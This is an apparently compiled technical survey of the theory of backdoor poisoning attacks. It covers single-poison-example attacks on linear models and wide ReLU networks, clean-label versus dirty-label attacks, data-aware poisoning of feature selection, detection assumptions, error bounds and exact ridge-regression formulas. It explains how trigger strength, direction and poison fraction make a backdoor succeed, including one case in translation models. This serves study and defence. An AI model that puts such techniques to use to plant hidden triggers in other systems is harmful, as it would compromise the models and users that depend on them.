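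An attacker may need more than one poisoned example, as a simple case in the plane shows. Clean inputs lie on the horizontal axis between −1 and 1, and are positive to the right of zero. The hypotheses are again lines through the origin, and the trigger moves an input up by 1. Suppose the attacker takes the negative input at −0.5, moves it up and labels it positive. Some lines that fit this example still classify as negative every triggered input that started to the left of −0.6, which is 40% of the triggered negatives. More poisoned examples reduce this share. With t of them chosen at random, even the line that fits the data but is worst for the attacker still classifies as negative, on average, only 1/(t + 1) of the triggered negatives, or 5% when t = 19.

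The attacker could also use a stronger trigger at test time. If the learner has fitted the poisoned example at −0.5 and the attacker moves test inputs up by 2 instead of 1, they all become positive. Manoj and Blum use the same trigger in training and testing, so they don't consider this option. The stronger test-time trigger is an important part of the proofs that use a single poisoned example.

The attacker may not need to know which directions the clean data leave unused. If the classes have margin γ, a random direction works as a trigger with probability 1 − δ once the number of features p is at least of order s log(s/δ)/γ². This is because most of a random vector then lies outside the subspace of the clean data. For s = 10, γ = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the bound is about 5,300 features, up to a constant.

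These guarantees require false labels. If the attacker added the trigger to examples of the target class and kept their labels, h* would still fit the whole training set. Empirical risk minimisation could then return h*, which ignores the trigger, so no number of correctly labelled examples could guarantee a backdoor. In the realisable setting, a clean-label backdoor depends on which hypothesis the learner returns from those that fit the data. Manoj and Blum treat clean-label attacks as a separate line of research.

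### One example in an unused direction

In *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proposed the one-poison hypothesis, that an attacker who doesn't know the training data can plant a backdoor in any machine learning model with a single poisoned example. The backdoor would almost certainly work on every triggered input and would not significantly harm ordinary predictions. They proved the hypothesis for linear classification and linear regression, and a 2026 revision adds a proof for some neural networks. It remains a conjecture for other models.

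Their linear classifier predicts the sign of the score βᵀx, as ridge regression does, but training chooses the weights β that minimise

½‖β‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yβᵀx),

where the sum runs over the training examples. After the penalty on large weights comes the hinge loss, which is zero for an example whose score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. A larger C gives the examples more influence relative to the penalty.

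Suppose no clean input has any component along the unit vector v. The attacker adds the single example αv with the label +1. Write c for the weight that the learner gives to the direction v. No clean example depends on c, so it appears only in

½c² + C · max(0, 1 − αc).

While the poisoned example's score αc is below 1, the slope of this expression is c − Cα. If α is greater than 1/√C, the slope is still negative as the score reaches 1, at c = 1/α, so increasing c from any smaller value lowers the expression. The optimal weights then give the poisoned example a score of at least 1.

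At test time the attacker adds a stronger copy of the trigger, Bαv. If all clean scores lie between −B and B, this raises every score by at least B, so none stays negative. With C = 1 and B = 5, a training trigger of length slightly more than 1 and a test trigger five times as long are enough.

Ridge regression behaves similarly. With one poisoned example among n, the one-feature formula from the first section gives an output of α²/(α² + nλ) on the trigger alone. The required strength therefore grows with the square root of n if λ stays fixed, but it doesn't grow if C stays fixed, because C multiplies the sum of the losses rather than their average.

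The clean predictions stay exactly the same. The squared length of β is c² plus the squared length of the remaining part, so the training objective separates into two independent problems. One involves only the clean data and has the same solution as without the attack. The other involves only the poisoned example, and its solution doesn't affect inputs without a component along v. To test this, Peinemann and colleagues added a feature that was zero in all the clean data. The clean and poisoned models gave identical outputs to two decimal places on 100 random test inputs.

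This proof makes no assumption about how the clean labels relate to the features, so it works whether the features determine the labels or the labels are random. The poisoned example, αv, consists of the trigger alone, like an image that is blank apart from a pattern in a corner. If the true function is a separator through the origin that uses only the clean data's subspace, αv lies on its boundary and has no correct label, so a ban on false labels would not clearly exclude the attack.

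If the attacker attaches the trigger to a real example instead, the strength of the backdoor depends heavily on the label. In the plane example, ridge regression with many examples and a small penalty gives the horizontal feature a weight of about 1.5, so the output is about −0.75 at −0.5 and 0.75 at 0.5. The weight on the trigger is proportional to the poisoned label minus this output. That difference is 1.75 for a negative input at −0.5 with the false label +1, but only 0.25 for a positive input at 0.5 with its true label. The mislabelled example therefore creates a backdoor seven times as strong. For the trigger alone, the difference is 1, so the strength falls between the two. Attaching the trigger to a real example also ends the exact separation, so the poison can slightly change the clean predictions.

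### Directions that the clean data use

Clean examples can interfere with the backdoor if they have a component along the trigger. In the first version of Peinemann and colleagues' proof, the attacker estimates the mean and variance of the clean data's total extent along a chosen direction and makes the poison strong enough to outweigh it. In the 2026 revision, the attacker draws the direction at random. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given input, so each clean example interferes only slightly.

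Let R be the length of the longest clean input, and let τ be a bound on the cosine of the angle between the trigger and every clean input. The attack on the linear classifier works if

α > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

The term nτR covers the worst case, in which all n clean examples oppose the poisoned one as strongly as possible. When τ is zero, the condition reduces to α > 1/√C, as before. The proof requires only that the clean labels be +1 or −1, so it holds even for the least favourable labels.

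The formula can require very large triggers. Peinemann and colleagues trained on about 2,000 messages from Spambase, a collection of spam and ordinary e-mails with 57 features. For the bound on the angles to hold with 99% probability, τ has to be about 0.56. The poisoned example must then be about 1,100 times as long as the longest clean one, so a simple check of input size would catch it. But in their experiments on Spambase, neither the poisoned example nor the test trigger was longer than the longest clean input. The pulls of clean examples partly cancel, and examples that the classifier already scores correctly by a wide enough margin exert no pull.

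Across the classification datasets tested, the poisoned models gave the attacker's label to every triggered test input. Accuracy on clean inputs dropped modestly in some cases. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the poisoned example was within the range of the clean data, but the test trigger was about four times as long as the longest clean image. A defender who checks inputs only during training would therefore miss this attack, but might catch it by also checking them at test time.

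The theoretical limit on the harm to clean predictions is weaker when the clean data also uses the trigger's direction. Peinemann and colleagues show that the model's risk on clean data is at most 1/(1 − 1/n) times its risk on the poisoned distribution, where n is the number of training examples and risk is the expected discrepancy from the best possible predictor. For n = 1,000 the factor is only 1.001. But the bound is small only if the learner does well on the poisoned distribution, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. The theorem also assumes that each training example is poisoned with probability 1/n. About 37% of training sets would then contain no poison at all, whereas the proof that the backdoor works assumes exactly one poisoned example. Bounds on the error of the backdoor itself often contain a factor 1/ε, where ε is the poisoning rate. They are too loose to be useful here because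 1/ε equals n.

The revision extends the attack to multilayer networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The layers must be very wide, and training must not move the weights far from their random starting values. Under these conditions, the angles and lengths of inputs change predictably from one layer to the next. The random poisoned example stays sufficiently distinct from the clean ones, and a strong enough example forces the network to learn its label.

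The proof for test inputs uses a property of ReLU networks without bias terms, which are constants added at each layer. Multiplying an input by a positive number α multiplies the output by α. If x_p is the poisoned example, then

f(x + αx_p) = α · f(x_p + x/α).

For large α, adding x/α to the poisoned example x_p barely changes it. The network already gives x_p a positive output, so it also gives x + αx_p a positive output. The trigger is so large that the original input no longer affects the sign of the output. Peinemann and colleagues also tested networks with three and five hidden layers on image and forest-cover data, and the backdoor worked on every test input there too. The theorem doesn't cover networks with bias terms or networks whose weights change substantially in training.

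### What the attacker has to know

Peinemann and colleagues contrast their attack with an earlier proof by Hoang, whose attacker knows every training example. In linear regression, the optimal weights are those at which the gradient, the vector of slopes of the training objective, is zero. Hoang's attacker picks any weights, computes the total gradient of the penalty and the clean examples at those weights, and adds one example whose gradient cancels that total, which makes the chosen weights optimal. This gives the attacker complete control over the model, but it requires knowing the exact total.

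The attacker in the 2026 revision needs much less. He knows the number of training examples, the longest length of a clean input, the range of the model's outputs, the model's design and the training method, including C. He doesn't need to see a clean example or know the distribution. For regression he also needs access to the trained model, because the triggered output has to equal a particular number, not just have the right sign. In regression experiments, attackers without this access used known labels in place of the model's outputs. They were less accurate, though a stronger poisoned example or a better-trained model narrowed the gap.

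*A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) proves that knowledge of the training set can make a large difference to an attacker. The data-aware attacker sees the training set before choosing the poison, while the data-oblivious attacker knows the distribution and the learning algorithm in full but has to choose the poison before the clean examples are drawn. Both may add k examples of limited size.

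The task is feature selection, in which the learner tries to find which features influence the label. The label is a number equal to a weighted sum of a few relevant features plus random noise. The learner uses the LASSO, a form of linear regression whose penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, discarding those features. The attacker wins by changing which features have non-zero weights. Deng and colleagues proved that for any k and any two probabilities ε₁ < ε₂, there is a problem of this kind in which no data-oblivious attacker wins with probability above ε₁, while some data-aware attacker wins with probability at least ε₂.

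The proof relies on chance correlations in the training set. An irrelevant feature can correlate with the label strongly enough that a few poisoned examples make the LASSO select it. Suppose there are 1,000 irrelevant features and each has an independent 1% chance of being this vulnerable. At least one almost certainly is, and an attacker who sees the data can find it. An attacker who can't see the data, and has enough poison for only one feature, succeeds 1% of the time. Spreading the poison over many features doesn't help, because the limit on the size of each example leaves too little poison for each one.

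That limit on the poison's size explains why this result is compatible with the one-poison theorem. Deng and colleagues note that without it, a single example could have an unlimited effect on the model. An attacker who can make the poison as large as he likes can make up for not knowing the data, and the term nτR in the one-poison theorem accounts for the size needed to do so. The goals also differ. A backdoor attacker can use any direction that the clean data leave mostly unused, whereas the feature-selection attacker has to find a weakness in one particular sample.

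In an experiment with 300 examples and 500,000 features, Deng and colleagues varied how much of the data the attacker could see, from 0% to 100%. Every poisoned example had a value of 1 for one chosen feature, 0 for all the others, and a label of 1, and the attacker used the data only to choose that feature. An attacker who saw none of the data needed significantly more poisoned examples than one who saw all of it. On two genetic datasets with few patients and thousands of genes, seeing half the data was not enough to identify the weakest feature. On MNIST, which is less noisy, seeing a much smaller share of the data already helped.

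Clean labels in this model depend on the features and on random noise, and the attacker may choose any label from −1 to 1. A poisoned example like those in the experiment would have a label of 0 without noise. The noise in the theorem's model has a standard deviation of ½, so honest sampling would give such an example a label of 1 or more about 2% of the time. A rule that accepts every label honest sampling could have produced would therefore accept each poisoned example, although honest sampling would be very unlikely to produce a long run of them. Deng and colleagues leave open what happens when the attacker must use correct labels.

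If the separation holds more widely, keeping training data secret could be a defence, for instance when several organisations train a model together using a cryptographic protocol that hides each one's data from the others. But the theorem shows only that the separation exists for some problems, and the one-poison attack shows that secrecy won't protect a linear model that accepts inputs of any size.

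### Backdoors and natural features

Even a defender who sees the whole training set may be unable to tell a trigger from an ordinary feature of the data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that backdoors cannot be detected without assumptions about the clean data or the attack.

In one example, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in the training set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a photograph of something else then made the trained model more likely to label it "cat". The poisoned pictures are correctly labelled and fairly realistic, and some real cats wear hats. A backdoor can also exist when nobody has tampered with the data. A model trained on ordinary ImageNet will label a picture of a fish "tennis ball" if someone adds a small tennis ball,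 and earlier work found that deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10.

A detector that sees only the training data cannot always distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature. Suppose 100 cats in an honest dataset happen to wear hats. An attacker could produce an identical dataset by starting with the same pictures without hats and adding the hats. Any detector must give the same answer for both datasets, so it is wrong about one of them. This argument requires no assumption about labels, so it applies to both clean-label and dirty-label attacks.

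Memorisation capacity creates the same problem when the labels are false. If the capacity is at least one, the class contains a hypothesis ĥ that matches h* on ordinary inputs and gives triggered inputs the attacker's label. If ĥ were the true function, the poisoned examples would be rare but correctly labelled. A learner can't rule this out from the hypothesis class alone. To call a label false, the defender needs to know more about how labels depend on features. For example, people can tell that a horse labelled "bird" is mislabelled only because they already know what horses and birds are.

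Manoj and Blum assume that the defender has a list of the changes that never alter a true label. The defender can then use adversarial training to look for a classifier that assigns every training example its given label, even after any change on the list. Suppose the data contain a clean negative example and a triggered copy labelled "positive". A classifier that ignores the trigger disagrees with the copy's label, and one that follows the trigger gives the wrong answer when it is added to the clean example. With enough clean data, the defender either finds a classifier that resists all the listed triggers or sees that the error is too high and rejects the training set. In trials on MNIST, the error in adversarial training rose with the share of poisoned data. Correctly labelled poison would not create this contradiction, so the defender would not detect it, but a classifier that passed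 this training would still ignore the trigger.

They also proved that, with this knowledge, removing enough of the poison and learning a classifier that resists it are nearly the same problem. A method for either yields a method for the other if the poison fraction is below 1/3 in one direction and 1/6 in the other.

Other defences rest on assumptions that their designers often left unstated. Khaddaj and colleagues identify several and explain how each can fail:

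| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples form a separate group in the network's internal representation | An attacker who knows the defence can design poison that blends in |
| The trigger is small or has a particular shape | A hat is neither small nor fixed in shape |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean inputs | Subtle clean-label poison can help it |
| Features that appear in many examples are enough for good accuracy | Real datasets contain rare features that also matter |

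The third assumption depends directly on labels. A model trained on a horse image labeled "bird" learns something false about horses, but it still learns something about birds from a correctly labeled bird image that contains a trigger.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength by how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. If g(k) is the average output after training on k such examples, the strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k). To illustrate the definition, they put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabeled them as one class, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The more images with red squares a model was trained on, the more confidently it assigned other such images to that class, while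 its outputs on clean images didn't change.

Their detection method assumes that the attacker's trigger is the strongest feature in the data, so it finds the examples that share the strongest feature and removes them. They prove that it works when the assumption holds, and report that it was effective against a range of standard attacks. They justify the assumption by arguing that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's own. That is a good reason to worry about natural features, but an attacker could still settle for a weaker trigger. Clean-label attacks may be especially likely to break the assumption, because the trigger competes with real features that already predict the correct label.

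## Error bounds for backdoors on general data

If features only partly determine labels, no hypothesis fits every training example, so proofs that depend on a perfect fit don't apply. A bound on expected error can still cover such data, for both ordinary and triggered inputs.

### Bounds based on the overlap of clean and triggered data

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) derives error bounds for backdoor attacks with two classes and a fixed trigger αv. The attacker selects each training example with probability ε, adds the trigger and assigns the target label. This is a dirty-label attack because selected examples from the other class become mislabelled.

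The learner estimates the probability that an input belongs to the non-target class. Its clean risk is the average gap between this estimate and the true probability on ordinary inputs. Its triggered risk is the average gap between the estimate and zero, the attacker's preferred value, on triggered inputs. The main assumption about the data is that each class becomes less dense with distance from its mean, as Gaussian and Student's t distributions do. If the gap is an absolute difference, the upper bounds are

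clean risk ≤ (R + h)/(1 − ε), and triggered risk ≤ (R + h)/ε.

R is the model's risk on the poisoned distribution, the mixture of clean and triggered data that it learns from. Triggered inputs have weight ε in this mixture, so the error on them can be as large as R/ε. The other term, h, is the share of a class's clean inputs that lie at least α/4 from the class mean in the direction v, for whichever class has the larger share. It accounts for the overlap between clean and triggered data, where even an ideal learner can't distinguish the two and must trade errors on one against errors on the other. The bounds also require that the trigger not move the target class onto the other class, so the step along v from the target class's mean to the other class's mean can be at most α/4.

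Neither bound includes a measure of how much the features reveal about the labels. Both hold in the same form whether the two classes' clouds of points overlap partly or coincide, as they do when labels are independent of features. The theorem therefore doesn't assume this independence, but it also can't show how an attack changes with how strongly the features and labels are related.

Wang and colleagues also prove lower bounds. If the trigger stays fixed and the non-target class has some density at a distance α from its mean, on the side away from the trigger, both risks stay above a positive level however much data the learner has. The theorem does not give a numerical value for this level because its constants are unspecified.

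A Gaussian example shows how loose the upper bound can be. Suppose the two classes are equally common, the trigger is perpendicular to the line between their means, the data's component along the trigger has variance one and is independent of everything else, and ε is 5%. With unlimited data and an ideal learner, R is zero and one can compute the triggered risk directly.

| Trigger strength α | Upper bound on triggered risk | Actual triggered risk of an ideal learner |
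|---|---|---|
| 4 | 635% | 6.2% |
| 8 | 91% | 0.01% |
| 12 | 5.4% | Below 0.000001% |

At a strength of 8, the backdoor works almost perfectly, but the theorem's error bound is 91%, which guarantees almost nothing. Part of this gap comes from simplification, since an intermediate step in the proof gives a tighter bound of 4.6%.

### Trigger size and direction

Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if, as the number of training examples n grows, the clean and triggered risks of the poisoned model both stay within a constant factor of the risk an unpoisoned model would have. For Gaussian classes and a fixed ε, they prove that success requires the trigger's strength to grow in proportion to √(ln n). If the data have variance one along the trigger and the unpoisoned model's risk falls like 1/√n, the upper bound guarantees success at a strength of about 4√(ln n), which is 12.1 for 10,000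 examples and 14.9 for a million.

The standard for success gets stricter as the unpoisoned model improves, but a fixed trigger leaves a fixed overlap. The trigger's strength therefore has to grow. The trigger of strength 8 in the table eventually counts as unsuccessful by this definition, even though its triggered risk settles at 0.01%. This means only that the backdoor is less accurate than the best possible model, a difference that would matter to few attackers.

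The proof works for any distribution whose density falls away from the mean, so the calculation can be repeated for other distributions. For a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the tail shrinks like 1/α³, so the trigger strength that guarantees success grows like n^(1/6). Increasing the number of examples from 10,000 to 1,000,000 more than doubles that strength, compared with a 22% increase for Gaussian data. An exact formula for Gaussian clouds would give the right-hand column of the table instead of the middle one, but it would not show whether heavier tails change the answer. However, the bounds shrink steadily as the trigger gets stronger, and the band between them is wide enough to contain a rise and fall like the one Flynn and colleagues found with their exact formula.

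The strength needed is also proportional to the standard deviation of the clean data in the trigger's direction. By these bounds, a trigger of strength 1.2 in a direction with standard deviation 0.1 is as good as a trigger of strength 12 in a direction with standard deviation 1. Wang and colleagues conclude that the attacker should choose the direction in which the clean data vary least.

The theorem states that this direction minimises both risks, but the proof shows only that it minimises the bounds on them. Suppose the risk lies between 1% and 50% for one direction and between 2% and 60% for another. Both bounds are lower for the first direction, but its true risk could be 40% while the second's is 3%. For linear models, exact formulas can identify the best direction.

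The simulation that supports the claim has a similar gap. It uses two classes with means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), a variance of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, 100 training examples and a poison fraction of 20%. The triggered error was lowest when the trigger was vertical. But the vertical direction has the least variance and is also perpendicular to the line between the means, so the experiment can't show which property explains the low error.

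If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, h is zero there and, by the theorem, every trigger in that direction succeeds, however small. Manoj and Blum's linear attack exploits the same unused directions, but this theorem also allows noisy labels. Wang and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why triggers can work even when people can't see them, and they extend the result to models that generate text or images. In a translation test, inserting one chosen word made a poisoned model produce the attacker's output more than 96% of the time, while a standard measure of translation quality fell by 0.3%.

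The claim about very small triggers assumes that the learner learns the poisoned distribution as fast as it would learn clean data. Ridge regression with a fixed penalty doesn't satisfy this assumption. In the one-feature example from the first section, with 1% poison and λ = 0.01, a trigger of strength 1 gave an output of 0.5. A trigger of strength 0.1 gives only 0.01, and more data doesn't increase this output because the formula doesn't include the sample size n.

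Tests on images mostly agree with the theory. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, raising the brightness of a small square trigger from 1 to 30, on a scale of 0 to 255, raised the share of triggered images classified as the target from 51% to 99%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 82% to 93%, as one would expect if faint triggers confuse the model about ordinary images. A test on MNIST varied the poison fraction:

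| Poison fraction ε | Clean accuracy | Triggered images given the target label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 41% |
| 1% | 98% | 92% |
| 10% | 98% | 99% |
| 90% | 94% | 100% |
| 99% | 42% | 100% |

The bound on clean error has 1 − ε in its denominator, so it becomes weak as ε approaches 1, where clean error is poorly measured. The bound on triggered error has ε in its denominator, so it becomes weak as ε approaches 0, where triggered error is poorly measured.

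Wang and colleagues say in an appendix that their technique also covers clean-label attacks, but they don't work out a bound, and one step of their argument would not carry over. In their dirty-label attack, triggered training examples have the same distribution as triggered test inputs, so a model that does well on the former does well on the latter. In a clean-label attack, all the triggered training examples come from the target class, while the test inputs that matter come from other classes. Suppose the two classes are Gaussian clouds with variance one in every direction and means μ and −μ, with ‖μ‖ = 2. At the centre of the triggered non-target cloud, where test inputs are most common, triggered training examples are about 3,000 times rarer than those test inputs. A low average error on the training distribution therefore puts almost no limit on the error there.

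### When the attacker leaves the labels alone

*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this difficulty. The attacker randomly selects a share q of the target class's images, adds a trigger that may differ from image to image, and keeps the labels. If the target class makes up 10% of the data, q = 10% corresponds to ε = 1%.

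The bound on clean error needs no condition on the trigger. Every example outside the target class is untouched, and the target examples that the attacker didn't pick are still a random sample of their class, so the standard theory applies to what is left. With high probability, every network of a given width W and depth D satisfies

clean error ≤ (4 − 2q)/(1 − q) · (error on the poisoned training set) + a term of order √(mW²D²/n)/(1 − q),

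where m is the number of classes, and a smaller term that depends on the confidence level. The first factor is 4 when nothing is poisoned, although the standard bound for clean data has a factor of 1, so the proof gives up a good deal even before the attack begins. The second term is far larger for realistic networks. With 10 classes, 50,000 examples, a width of 100 and a depth of 10, the square root is about 14, while no error rate can exceed 1. The bound guarantees that the clean error approaches a small value as n grows, but it doesn't explain why networks of ordinary size do well.

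Yu and colleagues tested how clean accuracy depends on q by modifying between 1,000 and 4,000 of the 5,000 images in one CIFAR-10 class. The first factor in the bound rises from 4.5 to 12 over this range. Measured accuracy fell only slightly, from 90–92% to 88–90%, where the ranges reflect different triggers.

The triggered error is harder to bound because a network can fit every triggered bird labelled "bird" by recognising birds, which does not determine how it will classify a triggered horse. The theorem therefore compares the poisoned network F with a reference network G trained on clean data, and places three conditions on the trigger.

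| Condition | Requirement | Part of the attack meant to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise | G gives triggered target-class images a low probability of belonging to the target class | A disturbance computed to mislead a clean network |
| Similarity | Triggers on other classes resemble those on the target class | A pattern that is much the same in every image |
| Independence from the image | F and G differ by about the same amount on the trigger alone as on an image with the trigger | A pattern simple enough for a linear rule to detect |

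Suppose F gives triggered birds a 0.98 probability of being birds and G gives them 0.03, so poisoning has added 0.95. By the independence condition, it also adds about 0.95 on the trigger alone, without the bird. The triggers used on horses look the same, so they produce the same increase. By the same condition, the increase is still about 0.95 when the trigger is on a picture of a horse. G's probability can't be below zero, so F gives the triggered horse a probability of at least about 0.95 of being a bird.

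Without the disguise, this argument fails at its first step. If G still recognises the triggered birds with probability 0.97, poisoning has added only 0.01, and we can't conclude anything about horses. This formalises why Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, in the attack described in the first section, made the birds harder to recognise before adding the pattern.

The independence condition replaces the false label. In the realisable setting, it rules out the true function, which fits all correctly labelled poison without containing a backdoor. That function gives triggered birds a much higher probability than G does, but does not do so for triggered horses. The condition therefore concerns the trained network as well as the trigger, and it assumes much of what one would like to prove. Yu and colleagues show that a sufficiently simple trigger satisfies it if the networks respond to simple features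 in a particular way. They prove that linear functions without a constant term, and certain increasing functions of them, respond this way, but for deep networks this remains an assumption. They describe the conditions as "quite complicated" and note that the bounds don't involve the training process.

Their attack applies the disturbance that hides the class to most of the image and puts the simple pattern in one corner. In tests published in 2024, they modified 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed no pixel by more than 16 steps out of 255. Between 90% and 93% of triggered test images received the target label, depending on the network, and clean accuracy was 91% or 92%. Seven earlier clean-label attacks had success rates between 23% and 75% under the same limit. Under their designers' own settings, many of which allow more visible changes, the rates were between 70% and 98%. With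 a limit of 8 steps, the new attack's success rate on one of the networks fell from 93% to 33%. Fine-tuning the poisoned model on clean data reduced the rate to 13%, close to the floor of 10% that comes from counting images already in the target class as successes.

A comparison of triggers supports the idea that the conditions work together. At 16 steps, the disguise alone succeeded 22% of the time, the simple pattern alone 30%, and the combination 93%. At 32 steps, however, plain random noise, identical in every image, succeeded 99% of the time. Yu and colleagues attribute this to strong noise also misleading a clean network and being easy to detect. The disguise alone reached 80% at 32 steps, even though its disturbances differ from image to image, so an attack can work without meeting the similarity condition.

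### Why a factor of 1/ε is uninformative for one poisoned example

Both bounds on triggered error divide by the poison fraction. For a trigger that is the same in every image, the explicit version of Yu and colleagues' bound contains the terms

4L/ε + 2√(ln(2/δ)/(εn)),

where L is the average loss on the poisoned training set and δ is the probability that the bound fails, apart from a small correction. The remaining terms, for the size of the network class and for any shortfall in the conditions, can only increase the total. The table takes 50,000 training examples, a risk R and a loss L of 0.001 each, and δ = 5%.

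| Poisoned examples | ε | R/ε in Wang and colleagues' bound | 4L/ε in Yu and colleagues' bound | Sampling term in Yu and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 5% | 2% | 8% | 8% |
| 500 | 1% | 10% | 40% | 17% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 100% | 400% | 54% |
| 1 | 1/n | 5,000% | 20,000% | 384% |

With one poisoned example, εn is 1, so the sampling term is 384% for every n. The bound therefore guarantees nothing, even for a network that fits the training data perfectly.

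More data doesn't make R/ε small either when ε is 1/n. The term then equals nR, so R would have to fall faster than 1/n for the bound to improve. Even in the realisable setting, the standard bound on R is roughly the VC dimension divided by n, which limits nR only to about the VC dimension. For linear separators with 100 features, the VC dimension is 101.

This weakness is hard to avoid in an argument that uses only the average risk. A model that is perfect on clean inputs and wrong on every triggered input has R = ε. With one poisoned example in 50,000, its risk is only 0.002%. The average risk doesn't separate this model from one with a flawless backdoor unless R is known to be well below ε. The one-poison theorem avoids the problem because its proof analyzes what a particular learner does with the poisoned example. Wang and colleagues leave open when an attack can succeed as the poison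 fraction tends to zero, and conjecture that this depends on both the learner and the data.

### Following a network through training

Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied the training process for a dirty-label attack on a two-layer network that applies the same weights to every patch of an image. They assume simple images in which one patch contains a feature multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), another contains strong random noise, and the rest contain faint noise. The feature is one of K equally common unit vectors at right angles to each other. Its sign determines the label, so this assumption is close to the opposite extreme from label independence.

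The attacker takes some images from outside the target class, replaces one background patch with a trigger αv at right angles to all the features, and changes the label. Li and Liu prove that clean accuracy and attack success both approach 100% if the product

ε · α² · K

grows without limit, along with technical conditions on the network and the noise. The decisive quantities are therefore the poison fraction, the length of the trigger relative to a feature, and the number of features.

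The number of features matters because the network learns the trigger and the features at the same time. With 10,000 images, 1% of them poisoned, and 500 features, each feature appears in about 20 images and the trigger in 100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the network learns the trigger εα³K times as fast as a feature. That is 5 times as fast if the trigger is as long as a feature, and 40 times if it is twice as long. A dataset with many rare features is therefore easier to attack than one with a few common features.

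The false label keeps the trigger dominant later in training. In a poisoned image, the feature indicates the true class and the trigger indicates the target class. The network's loss on that image stays high until the trigger outweighs the feature, so gradient descent keeps strengthening the trigger. If the image came from the target class and kept its label, the feature and the trigger would both indicate that class. The network could then fit the image without making the trigger stronger than a feature, and it might still classify a triggered image from another class correctly.

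This analysis has no factor of 1/ε, but its conditions on the trigger's length and the size of the training set imply that the number of poisoned examples must grow without limit. It therefore also doesn't cover an attack with only one poisoned example.

Li and Liu also measured how much poison an attack on MNIST needs. The smallest poison fraction they tested that gave more than 95% success was 4% with 4,000 training images, 3% with 6,000, and 2% with 8,000 or 10,000. These fractions amount to 160, 180, 160 and 200 poisoned images, so the number changed little while the fraction halved. Manoj and Blum's sample-size formula, which doesn't contain the number of clean examples, fits this pattern better than the product above, which depends on the fraction. But neither accounts for the result on the smallest training set, where 200 poisoned images among 2,000 gave a success rate of only 69%.

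## Exact formulas when labels are independent of features

For ridge regression, an exact calculation can replace the loose error bounds. Granziol and Flynn derived the distribution of a poisoned model's score on a triggered input in the proportional regime, where p/n tends to κ. They assumed that clean labels are independent of the features to keep the mathematics manageable. A later paper on kernel regression, *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), describes their setting as "random data with random labels".

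### The model with plenty of data

Each clean input is a list of p independent standard normal numbers. Half of the n training inputs have the label +1 and half have −1, regardless of their features. The attacker takes εn of the inputs labelled −1, adds the trigger αv to each and changes their labels to +1. The poison fraction ε can't exceed one half because only half of the inputs are labelled −1. At test time the attacker adds the same trigger to a new input x₀, and the attack succeeds if the score β̂ᵀ(x₀ + αv) is positive.

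If n is much larger than p, two averages over the training set determine the weights. One is the average of label times features. Clean examples contribute nothing to it, because their features average zero under either label, so it equals εαv. The other is the average of xxᵀ, which is I + εα²vvᵀ. Ridge regression adds λI to the second average, inverts the result and multiplies it by the first:

β̂ = εα/(1 + εα² + λ) · v.

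The average score of a triggered input is therefore

M = εα²/(1 + εα² + λ).

With 5% poison, a trigger of strength 4 and λ close to zero, M is 0.8/1.8 = 0.444. The score gets less than halfway to the attacker's label of 1 because clean inputs also vary along v and their labels are random. As the trigger gets stronger, M approaches 1.

### The derivation in the proportional regime

When p is comparable to n, the sample averages no longer approach their ideal values. The clean data have variance one in every direction, but the eigenvalues of the sample matrix (1/n)XXᵀ, which are the sample variances along its main axes, spread out. At κ = 0.5 they range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Their limiting distribution is the Marchenko–Pastur distribution.

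Granziol and Flynn start by writing the poisoned data as a small change to the clean data:

Z = X + α√(εn) · vuᵀ.

Here u is a list of n numbers, equal to 1/√(εn) for the poisoned examples and 0 for the others. The change has rank one, meaning that every column is a multiple of the same vector v, so the attack adds only one new direction to the data, however many examples the attacker poisons.

The ridge solution contains the inverse matrix Q = ((1/n)ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹, called the resolvent. Multiplying out (1/n)ZZᵀ gives the clean matrix, a term εα²vvᵀ and two cross terms between v and the random features of the poisoned examples. The Woodbury formula then expresses the poisoned resolvent in terms of the clean one and the inverse of a 3 × 3 matrix. This matrix stays 3 × 3 as p and n grow, so each entry can be replaced by its limit.

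For the clean resolvent, they use a deterministic equivalent. This is a fixed matrix that can stand in for a random one in certain calculations, such as the product aᵀQb for fixed unit vectors a and b. The clean resolvent behaves like rI, where r is the average of 1/(s + λ) over the eigenvalues s. In other words, it treats every fixed direction alike. The poisoned resolvent behaves in the same way at right angles to v, but along v it multiplies by

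r/(1 + εα²g), where g is the average of s/(s + λ).

Another difficulty is that each training example also helps to determine the resolvent that multiplies it. The proof removes the example from the resolvent and corrects for the removal, which divides its contribution by 1 + κr. Since r/(1 + κr) equals g, the weight along the trigger tends to εαg/(1 + εα²g). Multiplying by the test trigger's strength α gives the average triggered score:

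M = εα²g/(1 + εα²g), with g = (1 + κ + λ − √((1 − κ + λ)² + 4κλ))/(2κ).

This is the corrected formula; the 2025 text has an extra factor of two. As κ tends to zero, g tends to 1/(1 + λ) and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

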